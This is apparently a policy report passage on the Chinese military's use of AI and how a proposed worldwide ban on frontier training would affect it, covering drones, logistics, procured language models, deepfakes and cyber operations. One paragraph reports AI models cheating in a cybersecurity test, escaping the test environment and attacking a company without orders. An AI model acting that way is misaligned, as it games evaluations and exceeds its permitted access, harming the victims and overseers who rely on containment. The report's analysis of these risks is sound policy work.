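A small drone has little room or electricity for a computer. But a module smaller than a credit card, drawing about 15 watts, can perform tens of trillions of simple operations a second. The image recognizer from the earlier examples needs 10 billion operations per picture. At 30 pictures a second, that is 0.3 trillion, which leaves plenty for navigation and the swarm's calculations.

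A large language model is a poor fit for a drone's onboard computer, which might have 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory. A model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes, and the computer has to read all of them for every word or piece of a word it produces. A bigger computer in a ground station could run such a model to turn an officer's orders into tasks for the swarm, but the small models on the drones would still handle flight and object recognition.

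Training those small models takes little compute. The recognizer trained in about two hours on one H100. Engineers can train a flight controller in a simulator. For a controller with 100,000 parameters that practices for a billion steps, the network itself needs about $6 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, a five-thousandth of the recognizer's total, although the simulator needs more. If the enemy repaints its vehicles or changes its radar, the PLA could retrain the models overnight, though it would first need pictures of any new paint.

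More capable AI would help most when a drone loses contact with its operator and encounters something its designers didn't foresee, such as a bus full of civilians beside the launcher it was sent to destroy. Small models handle such cases badly, and a ban on advanced AI would preserve that weakness. The PLA would have to choose between drones that need a link to an operator and drones that make crude decisions without one.

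### Quantity against quality

The United States has long preferred fewer, better weapons. In the RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette et al. (2026) argue that AI may favor the side with more weapons. An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit or ejection seat, and nobody has to spend years learning to fly it. As ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains, a military could treat it more like a missile, store it for years and accept its loss.

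The argument relies on equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of aircraft on each side, and let $a$ and $b$ be the rates at which one aircraft of each side destroys enemy aircraft. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

and from these it follows that $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. A side's strength is thus its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Twice the quality doubles the strength, but twice the numbers quadruple it.

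In the study's main example, 300 robotic fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, meet 950 cheaper ones. The strengths are $9 \times 300^2 = 810{,}000$ and $950^2 = 902{,}500$, so the cheaper side wins with about 300 aircraft left. The ratio of nine is based on the German Me 262 jet's approximate advantage over the American P-51 in 1945. Burdette and colleagues think this is about the largest advantage that quality can give against a sophisticated opponent. They also estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 would, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost as much as 202 J-20s.

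ScienceBlog overstates the result when it writes that the cheaper swarm wins every time. A swarm of 900 aircraft only draws, and the equations assume that all the aircraft can fight at once. If the 950 arrive in three equal waves, the 300 better fighters destroy all of them and have about 238 left. Keeping large numbers together over a distant battlefield takes fuel, bases and communications, and the enemy will attack all three. A weapon that disables many drones at once, such as a powerful microwave beam, would also invalidate the assumption that each kill takes a separate shot.

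Cheap drones can also serve as decoys. The RAND study describes software that would coordinate physical and electronic decoys with fake radio traffic to overwhelm the enemy's analysts. Such software would help American ships hide from Chinese missiles at least as much as it would help the PLA.

If numbers do matter more, so does manufacturing capacity, and China is very strong there. The Chinese company DJI dominates the world market for small commercial drones, and Wang and colleagues call China a global leader in low-cost drone production. *China's CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026) reports on two new low-cost military models designed for mass production. In a long war, production can decide how long a force lasts. A side that starts with 10,000 drones, loses 500 a day and builds 300 a day runs out after 50 days, but it would not run out if it built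 500 a day. Scharre (2026), an American specialist on military AI, argues that the United States won't have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

After the American commander in the Pacific spoke of filling the Taiwan Strait with unmanned systems, a Chinese defense ministry spokesman said that the PLA had better unmanned technology, production capacity and inventory, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Unveils New Unmanned Weapons Aimed at Taiwan at the Zhuhai Airshow*. The claim about production capacity is easy to believe, but the others are hard to check, and a spokesman has good reason to exaggerate.

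Even China's production advantage would carry over only partly to a war for Taiwan. The strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, too far for most small quadcopters. The PLA would have to carry them across on ships or in aircraft like the SS-UAV, a huge drone that releases swarms of smaller ones. The News International's *China's largest air show takes off with fighter jets, attack drones* listed the SS-UAV among the exhibits for the 2024 show. A defender on the island could launch small drones from a truck. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) argue in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could help the United States defeat an opponent with bigger forces. The American military first has to adopt them, and Steckler (2026) identifies eight bottlenecks to adoption in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*.

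Whether a ban would weaken China's numerical advantage depends on how intelligent the cheap aircraft have to be. Only the most demanding missions seem to need AI that doesn't exist yet. For those, a ban would keep pilots in cockpits and preserve the value of American quality. In 2023, well before today's frontier models, trained software flew a modified American F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one. One-way attack drones, decoys and scouts need less capable AI. Under a ban, China could therefore still build most of the cheap aircraft that Burdette and colleagues describe, and so could the United States if it built the factories.

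### Flown by hand in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best test of drones so far, and it gives only limited support to the idea of autonomous swarms. Wang and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that people still fly most drones there by hand, one at a time and without coordination. Both armies have had years of combat and strong incentives to automate, so swarms would probably be common there by now if they were easy to use in battle.

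Some explanations are more compatible with the PLA's hopes. Human pilots are available and good at the job, and a drone that trails a fiber-optic cable is immune to radio jamming. Many Ukrainian drones also fly only 10 or 20 kilometers. Over the Taiwan Strait, where distances are longer and cables useless, the PLA would need autonomy more than either army in Ukraine does. But because of those longer distances, the war in Ukraine also provides less evidence about what would work there. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* warns against treating a revolution in close fighting along a static front as a revolution in how militaries should build their whole force.

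The PLA also lacks the data that Ukraine and Russia collect every day. According to The Decoder, CSET found that the PLA has too few classified images of foreign weapons and too few recordings of the signals that enemy radars emit. It can watch thousands of videos from Ukraine, but these mostly show Russian and Ukrainian vehicles in fields and villages, and the PLA needs to recognize American ships and Taiwanese launchers. A more capable general model might learn from fewer examples. Until the PLA has such a model, large exercises and patrols near Taiwan are probably its best source of new data.

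### Warehouses, spare parts and trucks

The PLA's most concrete reported use of AI is in logistics, which gets less attention than swarms. Local units of the army, navy and air force have said they use AI to manage warehouses, and they are moving toward fully automated "smart warehouses" that would find and send out equipment quickly in an emergency.

Predictive maintenance is still mostly in research papers. Software would use sensor readings and repair records to estimate when a part is likely to fail, so that mechanics could replace it first. Suppose 2% of a brigade's working vehicles break down each day. After ten days without repairs, 82% would still run. If mechanics could prevent half of the breakdowns, 90% would still run. This would be especially useful to the PLA because it lacks a professional maintenance force, according to earlier RAND research that Wang and colleagues cite.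 PLA researchers have also proposed predicting how much fuel aircraft will need and adjusting deliveries as a battle develops.

The PLA can borrow transport technology from China's large civilian market for self-driving vehicles. The software would need changes, since a military truck may have to drive without lane markings, map updates or a satellite signal. Automating a supply convoy is still easier than automating a swarm attack, because the route is usually known and a truck can stop and wait for help if its software can't handle a situation.

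Most of this software is narrow AI that would remain available under a ban. Humanoid robots are a possible exception. Tang Xueqin and two colleagues at the logistics force's engineering university imagine robots that carry supplies into dangerous areas and repair equipment in the field, some with 3D printers to make parts. They acknowledge that energy supply, motion control and unreliable algorithms are still obstacles. More capable general AI might help with motion control and reliability, so a ban could delay such robots. They would need better batteries with or without a ban.

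## General-purpose models, cyber operations and chips in the PLA

PLA units and their traditional suppliers can train much of the narrow AI in drones, missiles and warehouses themselves, but they depend on commercial laboratories such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for general-purpose models. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (CSET, April 2026) that, to their knowledge, these companies rather than the government develop the country's most capable models. A halt to frontier training would therefore affect the PLA through these companies.

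### How a commercial model reaches a military network

Chinese laboratories release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. For example, Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a license that allows free use in any country, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI, judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model available at the time.

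A PLA unit that wants to use such a model publishes a request. The winning contractor downloads the parameters, installs them on servers inside a military network and connects the model to the unit's documents or sensors. The contractor may also train it a little further on the unit's own data. The contractor can do all this without the laboratory's help or knowledge.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese models. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (Prokerala, 2026), a news account of their report, says one PLA project required models from four companies to work entirely on an internal network without internet access. Nobody abroad can switch off a copy on such a network, so it would keep working under a ban.

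Chinese models owe some of their ability to distillation from American models, in which engineers train a model on a stronger model's answers. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for Reuters and found that military researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The resulting models are small and specialized, and can run without a large data center. The House committees accuse China's commercial laboratories of distillation on a much larger scale, through fraudulent accounts. The Chinese government rejects such accusations in a press release translated by CSET. To the extent that the accusations are true, each advance in American models also helps the PLA a little, and a halt in the United States would end that help.

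The laboratories may not always publish their best models. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a large AI conference in China, found that laboratory leaders felt no government pressure to close their models, but says this is unlikely to last. Closing them would hurt foreign users far more than the PLA, since a Chinese company could hardly refuse its own military.

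### What PLA units have asked for

McFaul and Bresnick describe four requests for systems that would use a DeepSeek model. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Most of these tasks are office work. To analyze flight paths, the language model would probably run a specialized program and explain the results, such as that a patrol aircraft had left its usual route.

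Another unit wanted to use DeepSeek in a command system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek would presumably run at a ground station, while smaller models on board steered the vehicles.

In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a closed network where people practice attacking and defending computers. The range had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice dated July 10 that uses the same two phrases and may concern the same range or a second one. The fourth request was for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems.

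The House committees found other examples. In October 2024 the PLA sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network, and in January 2026 it sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for an "intelligent command information system". The project that required four companies' models on an isolated network was for developing software and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The PLA also wanted a model to help write and check medical records.

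These are examples, and nobody has published a full count. McFaul and Bresnick announced a larger study of the PLA's language model purchases, which was still forthcoming in April 2026. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents with requests for DeepSeek, posted over about six months of 2025 on a procurement site that carries around 25,000 notices a day. At that point the PLA was trying out language models in many places but had not reorganized its work around them. Recorded Future's June 2025 study *Artificial Eyes* concluded that the PLA had probably bought generative AI for intelligence work.

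PLA researchers disagree about how far to trust these models. Some at the National University of Defense Technology recommend DeepSeek for electronic warfare, where it would combine data from radars, satellites and drones. According to the Jamestown Foundation, one paper describes DeepSeek as about an eighth the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 and suggests running it on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and DeepSeek's main models have 671 billion parameters, far too many for a drone's computer. Experts at an army artillery academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too big for small vehicles and recommend V3 as more compact, but the two models are the same size. If the Jamestown Foundation summarizes these papers correctly, some PLA researchers did not yet know the models very well.

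The academy's other, more serious complaint is that V3 sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other defense institutes found that response times varied and that the tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

Better models would probably reduce such errors, but existing ones can already translate, summarize and draft, which is much of what the PLA has asked for. McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's frontier laboratories would slow the PLA too. That seems right for agents and cyber operations, but much less so for office work. In an article summarized by Hvylya, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul describe a PLA that is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on incremental gains.

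### Military-civil fusion and the suppliers

Military-civil fusion is Beijing's name for its effort to join the defense and civilian economies. Deng Xiaoping introduced an earlier policy in 1978 that encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present strategy in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of his defense policy. The strategy aims to open military contracts to civilian companies and bring their technology into the PLA. The government offers subsidies and tax breaks to companies that adapt civilian products for military use. Officials now use the term less in public, but their goals have not changed.

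The best data on the results come from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which analyzed CSET's 2,857 contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. It found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one AI-related contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA still lead, holding eleven of the top fifteen places. The state-owned companies with the most contracts were CETC (military electronics), CASC (space) and NORINCO (arms).

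Below the top winners, private companies are far more common. Nearly three quarters of the 338 repeat winners reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two thirds of these private companies were founded after 2010. Their true share may be smaller, because McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies disclose about their owners.

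The number of awards made between May and December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20% (McFaul and colleagues give 16%). The contracts are small. The 2,090 notices that state a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Renting 10,000 H100s for 17 days, enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters, would cost about $8 million at two dollars per chip per hour, more than 30 times the average contract. Contracts of this size can pay for a team to adapt an existing model, but not for training a new large one.

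Private companies seem to do especially well at selling language models. They won most of the contracts the Jamestown Foundation found for DeepSeek systems. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a company from Shanxi province that is cleared for classified projects and builds its servers mainly around Huawei chips.

Open release makes part of military-civil fusion unnecessary, since the PLA can download public models without any special policy. Closer ties with AI companies could still give it engineers' help or early access to unreleased models. There is some evidence of such ties. The House committees report that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees believe the bureau's work includes cyber espionage, and have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between it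 and the company. But they do not say what the visitors discussed, and their chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts, which gives them a reason to assume the worst about the visits.

### Sixteen H100s

PLA units also ask for the chips themselves. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States bars companies from selling to China. The laboratory wanted to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using two language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek's model of that size is a version of Llama, from the American company Meta, that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own R1, so the laboratory probably planned to use a partly American model.

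Sixteen H100s are useless for training a frontier model. At 40% of their top speed, they would need about 30 years for the $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP that the model with 100 billion parameters requires. Adapting an existing model is another matter. To train a 70-billion-parameter model further on 100 million tokens of military text takes

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{8} = 4.2 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

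which the same chips could finish in under two hours. They could also run something much larger. Zhipu's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, according to CNAS (2026), an American research organization. At one byte per parameter it would take up 744 gigabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A single laboratory could therefore run a model close to the frontier of early 2026 with the number of chips that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites.

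McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2025 one unit wanted a server with H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, to run simulations. A year earlier another unit tried to rent computing time and required Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. Universities are another channel. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million, and that some of the buyers obscured ties to the military or intelligence agencies.

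Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has dismissed concerns about such sales, saying that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk and that China does not need them to build its military. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument because Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China, and the public requests show that some PLA units want its products. But he may still be right that the PLA could manage without them. Many of the requests require domestic technology, and Huawei's chips can run existing models, even if they are slower. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses.

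American chips matter more to the PLA's suppliers, which need them by the thousand to train new models. DeepSeek trained its models on chips designed in the United States, and in December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 to China. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) also describes illegal purchases. Chinese laboratories are slowly becoming less dependent on American chips. Beijing has told them to limit their use of foreign chips, DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their models on domestic ones, and Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei chips. Export controls hold China back only as long as it needs American chips, while a worldwide halt to training would apply regardless of who made the chips.

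### Deepfakes and influence operations

A deepfake is a realistic fake video, image or recording of a person. Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". An operator could search the library for a face, put it on someone else's body, and generate scenes with matching voices. PLA units also wanted software to detect deepfakes.

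Other requests were for tools to choose the audience. One was for a language model that would gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyze the people the PLA wanted to influence. Another was for software to simulate how a message spreads through a social network. A third was for a system to rehearse social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away secrets or access. Some of the tools are for use inside China. One unit asked for portable deepfake systems for Tibet, and another wanted them along with translation loudspeakers and drones for addressing crowds.

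Influence operations probably gain less from frontier progress than the PLA's other uses of general models, because writing is no longer the difficult part. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations a day to write 10,000 daily posts of 200 words each. One H100 could do that in roughly an hour, even at a tenth of its top speed. It is harder to get real people to see and believe the posts, and to know whether they did. A better model might argue more persuasively or hold a long conversation with each target. But under a ban, the PLA could still produce more fake text and video than it could easily get people to read or watch.

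### Why cyber operations gain most

Much of the work in a cyber operation is reading and writing. An attacker reads unfamiliar code to find a mistake, writes a program to exploit it, and then has to make sense of a network he has never seen. Defenders read the same code to repair it. This work resembles ordinary programming, so when developers improve a general-purpose model for commercial programmers, it also gets better at breaking into computers. Narrow AI can recognize a known virus, but it can't do much with a system its designers didn't anticipate.

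Developers can also improve models quickly in this field because a program usually either works or fails, which gives a clear training signal. A model can do nearly all of a cyber operation by itself, with few of the physical delays involved in a missile strike, where better judgment cannot make the missile fly faster or bring a satellite overhead.

A moderate improvement in reliability can turn an assistant that needs constant help into a system that works alone, because the chance of failure adds up over a long task. Suppose an operation takes 20 steps and a single failure ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the operation 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 82% of the time. This calculation is too simple, since real models can notice a mistake and try again, but it shows how much small differences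 at each step can matter.

That change came in 2026. *Open-source AI fuels global tech ecosystem* (Cheng, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reported that in July OpenAI models cheated in a cybersecurity test, escaped from the test environment and, without orders, attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model, then helped people analyze and contain the attack. The episode is useful evidence about AI in both cyber attack and defense.

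Chinese models have come close to the best American ones in cyber operations sooner than in most other fields. In the spring, Anthropic kept its model Mythos Preview from general release because of what it could do. By June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asokan's *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (2026). In August, Zhipu said that its next model, GLM-5.3, had outscored the newer Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). A September report by an American laboratory, cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (working attack programs) about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee adds that a user can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars'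 worth of computing.

### What nobody knows about Chinese use

China was good at cyber operations long before general-purpose models existed. Probasco and colleagues cite two large Chinese campaigns, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, against American telecommunications and infrastructure. The Pentagon says China would use cyberattacks in a war to disrupt an enemy's command systems, supply lines and critical infrastructure. A better model would strengthen a cyber force that already knows what to attack, whereas the PLA first has to fix more basic weaknesses in joint command and submarine hunting.

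It is unknown whether the PLA uses language models in real attacks. In the public part of their report, the House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, but the report also has a classified annex. McFaul and Bresnick warn that procurement documents offer little insight into offensive work. The Anhui request shows that a unit wanted to practice with these models, which is a natural step toward using them, but the unit may also have wanted to train defenders against realistic attacks. Many of the PLA's other cyber requests are clearly defensive, such as those for software that lures intruders into decoy systems and traces their origin.

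One PLA unit requested AI software to test several encryption methods. One of them was probably MISTY1, which the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may hope to read messages it collected years ago. The same software could also help the PLA choose safer encryption for itself.

Attacks by others give some idea of what is possible. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Criminals anywhere can download the same tool, so its use doesn't point to the PLA, and investigators who find signs of a Chinese model in an attack learn little about who was behind it.

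If China and the rest of the world stopped training stronger models now, the PLA would keep models that can already find software flaws and write exploits. Defenders could run the same models on their own code, and as they fixed the flaws these models can find, the PLA's copies would gradually become less useful against well-maintained networks. Old equipment in power stations and ports would stay vulnerable much longer because its owners rarely update it. The PLA would lose more by going without the next generations of models, which could find flaws that today's models miss and run whole campaigns with few people. Cyber operations are probably the use of AI where the PLA would lose the most from a ban in absolute terms.

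## What a worldwide ban would forbid and what it would leave

The PLA plans to use AI for tasks ranging from recognizing ships to running whole cyber campaigns, and how many of these a ban would reach depends on its terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out such terms in fifteen articles with commentary. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would halt progress in general AI, possibly for decades, until people can make it safe. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist yet.

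### The terms of MIRI's draft

The draft sorts training runs by the total number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Requires advance approval and monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

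To make these limits enforceable, the draft also controls chips. Within 120 days, every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility, where monitors check what the chips are used for. Owners keep their chips and may keep running existing models on them. If the monitors cannot tell whether the chips are being used for something forbidden, the operator must switch them off. Smaller groups can stay anywhere, but a government may not split a large cluster to escape the rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule affects almost no private individuals.

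The United States and China would run the agreement together as the only initial members of its Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body under the council would handle approvals and inspections and could propose new limits. In an emergency, its director could immediately change the limits for thirty days.

Members could still buy and sell AI chips, and the draft presumes approval for such sales. That could let China buy American chips that it can't get now because of export controls, though the draft doesn't oblige the United States to sell them. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole council, so Washington could keep blocking them.

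### Which models fit under the limits

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model's parameter and token counts determine roughly where it falls. The same rule works for an image recognizer that treats patches of each picture as tokens. With 200 patches per picture, $10^{11}$ tokens come to 500 million pictures, counting repeats. The last column is based on sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed, which gives about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in a year.

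| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Status | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship detector | 100 million | $10^{11}$ | $6 \times 10^{19}$ | Free | 2.6 hours |
| Small language model | 7 billion | $2 \times 10^{12}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | Monitored | 5 months |
| Large language model | 70 billion | $1.5 \times 10^{13}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | Prohibited | 31 years |

At that speed, sixteen H100s would pass $10^{22}$ FLOP in 18 days and reach $10^{24}$ in five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume that the chips waste less time and run twice as fast by using less precise numbers. On either estimate, an unmonitored site can train any narrow model the PLA is likely to want, but not a new large language model.

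The PLA's own AI contracts are too small to fund a training run of the size the ban would forbid, so the ban would affect the PLA mostly through the commercial labs whose models it uses.

Those laboratories' existing models would remain legal. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. The PLA could keep running R1 indefinitely, but nobody could train another model like it from scratch. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, because anyone can already download many of them.

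The 16-chip limit would hardly hinder a headquarters that only runs such models. Even at a tenth of their top speed, sixteen H100s running a 100-billion-parameter model could generate nearly a million 500-word answers a day.

The draft's limit on further training, $10^{23}$ FLOP, matters more. DeepSeek built R1 by training its earlier model V3 to reason. V3 had taken about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so the step to R1 probably exceeded the limit. Fitting a model to military documents takes much less compute. Without any approval, a PLA unit could train a 70-billion-parameter model on another 24 billion tokens, as much text as 170,000 long books. The draft would therefore let the PLA teach an old model military vocabulary and procedures, but would make it hard to improve the model's reasoning much.

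The later the agreement takes effect, the better the permitted models will be. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI imagines it starting one or two years after the proposal, between late 2026 and late 2027. Until then, each new open-weight model adds to what the PLA may keep. An agreement signed in 2025 would have left it with DeepSeek-R1, but one signed today would leave it with models that can build working exploits.

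The delay could also make the terms stricter. Scher and colleagues allow free use of existing models because those of August 2025 did not seem dangerous enough to restrict. They warn that once running a model is enough to cause catastrophic harm, governments have to control its use as well as its training. Negotiators in 2027 might therefore restrict the strongest cyber models that already exist. The PLA would then lose capabilities it has now, which would not happen under the 2025 text.

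### What the draft leaves unsaid about armed forces

No article permits or forbids military uses of AI as such. The articles mention armed force only as a last resort against someone building superintelligence. A missile's ship detector is therefore as legal as a fishing boat's, if both stay under the same limits. In a note on definitions, Scher and colleagues give image recognition as an example of an "obviously-safe" system that the agreement should not cover, though they presumably did not have missiles in mind.

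MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler. The essay does not address what members may do to each other with the AI they keep. The comparison suggests that they could still prepare for war with each other, since the wartime allies stayed armed and were soon doing so.

The draft also allows the technical body to exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and other activities that the body's director considers safe. The body may even allow some of these activities to exceed $10^{24}$ FLOP. Nothing in the draft excludes military trucks from the exemption for self-driving vehicles, but the United States and China could each veto the other's requests.

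The lack of a special rule for armies would hurt them most between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. To train a model in that range, the PLA would have to submit its code, give the technical body's staff supervised access to all its training data, and get written approval from an American inspector at the site. The staff could also ask for the finished model, and the technical body would have to share all its information with both governments. The PLA would be very unlikely to show the United States the sonar recordings it hopes to use to recognize American submarines. For secret models, the practical limit would therefore be $10^{22}$ FLOP, a hundredth of the official limit.

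That is still a generous limit for narrow AI. The ship detector uses less than 1% of it. An image model with a billion parameters trained on 10 billion images would slightly exceed it, at $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A new language model would have to be small. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so $10^{22}$ FLOP is enough for about 9 billion parameters. The PLA would do better to adapt a larger existing model.

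The draft's definition of a chip cluster might also cover weapons. It counts AI chips together if they are in the same place or work together over a network. Suppose a drone's onboard computer can do 40 trillion simple operations a second. By the draft's measure, which also accounts for numerical precision, that is about a fiftieth of an H100. About 800 such drones in one depot, or in one swarm, would then be a cluster the PLA has to declare. Scher and colleagues surely did not intend this, and they leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. But negotiators would have to exempt weapons explicitly or accept foreign inspectors in drone depots.

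The draft provides for lighter and more automated checks at sensitive sites, and the commentary names militaries and intelligence agencies as data center owners who may not want any monitoring at all. Someone would still have to verify that no forbidden training takes place in military data centers, at some risk to military secrets.

The closest thing to a rule on military use is in an appendix that sketches how the two countries might build up to the agreement. As an early step, they would promise not to use AI for certain purposes, which the appendix does not list. They would also promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and financial systems. The Pentagon expects China to attack infrastructure in a war, so this pledge would probably conflict with the PLA's plans. But Scher and colleagues offer the appendix only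 as an illustration, and none of the fifteen articles provides a way to check such a promise.

### What would happen to each PLA function

The table below applies the draft to the PLA's uses of AI. "Slowed" means the PLA would need approval or an exemption, or would have to use smaller models or older chips. "Stopped" means the function needs a general model better than any that exists when the agreement takes effect.

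| PLA function | AI it needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing ships, radars and submarines | Narrow AI, about $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP | Untouched |
| Tracking targets and assigning weapons to them | Ordinary algorithms and small models | Untouched |
| Missile guidance and swarm flight | Small models on existing chips | Untouched |
| Warehouses, spare parts and fuel planning | Ordinary algorithms and small models | Untouched |
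| Listing options for a commander | Optimization software and existing general models | Untouched |
| Translation, office work, deepfakes and propaganda | Existing general models | Untouched |
| Finding software flaws that today's models can find | Existing general models | Untouched |
| One large model for images from every kind of sensor | More than $10^{22}$ FLOP of training on secret data | Slowed |
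| Self-driving supply trucks and humanoid robots | Large narrow models, perhaps better general ones | Slowed |
| Running larger models on board drones | More efficient chips | Slowed |
| Planning whole campaigns better than today's models can | Future general models | Stopped |
| Seeing through new kinds of deception | Future general models | Stopped |
| Drones that handle unforeseen situations alone | Probably future general models | Stopped |
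| Cyber campaigns with few people, against flaws that today's models miss | Future general models | Stopped |

Most of what the PLA has publicly asked for is in the untouched rows. The stopped rows contain much of what its theorists hope for, including the later stages of intelligentized warfare. Those rows are also the least certain, because nobody knows whether the next few generations of models would have delivered these abilities.

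Some progress in the stopped rows could continue without new training. If an existing model completes a cyber operation only 12% of the time, but the attacker can try 20 times without alerting the defenders, the chance that at least one attempt works is $1 - 0.88^{20}$, or about 92%. Better instructions and software around the model can help too. The draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques such as prompting, which don't change a model's parameters, but the commentary counts better algorithms for running models among the research a ban would need to cover. How much the PLA could still gain from its old models would depend on how the technical body resolved this difference.

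### Why the draft also restricts research

A limit on operations gets weaker every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that models that had never taken the same test could be compared. It found faster gains than earlier work, about sixfold a year according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

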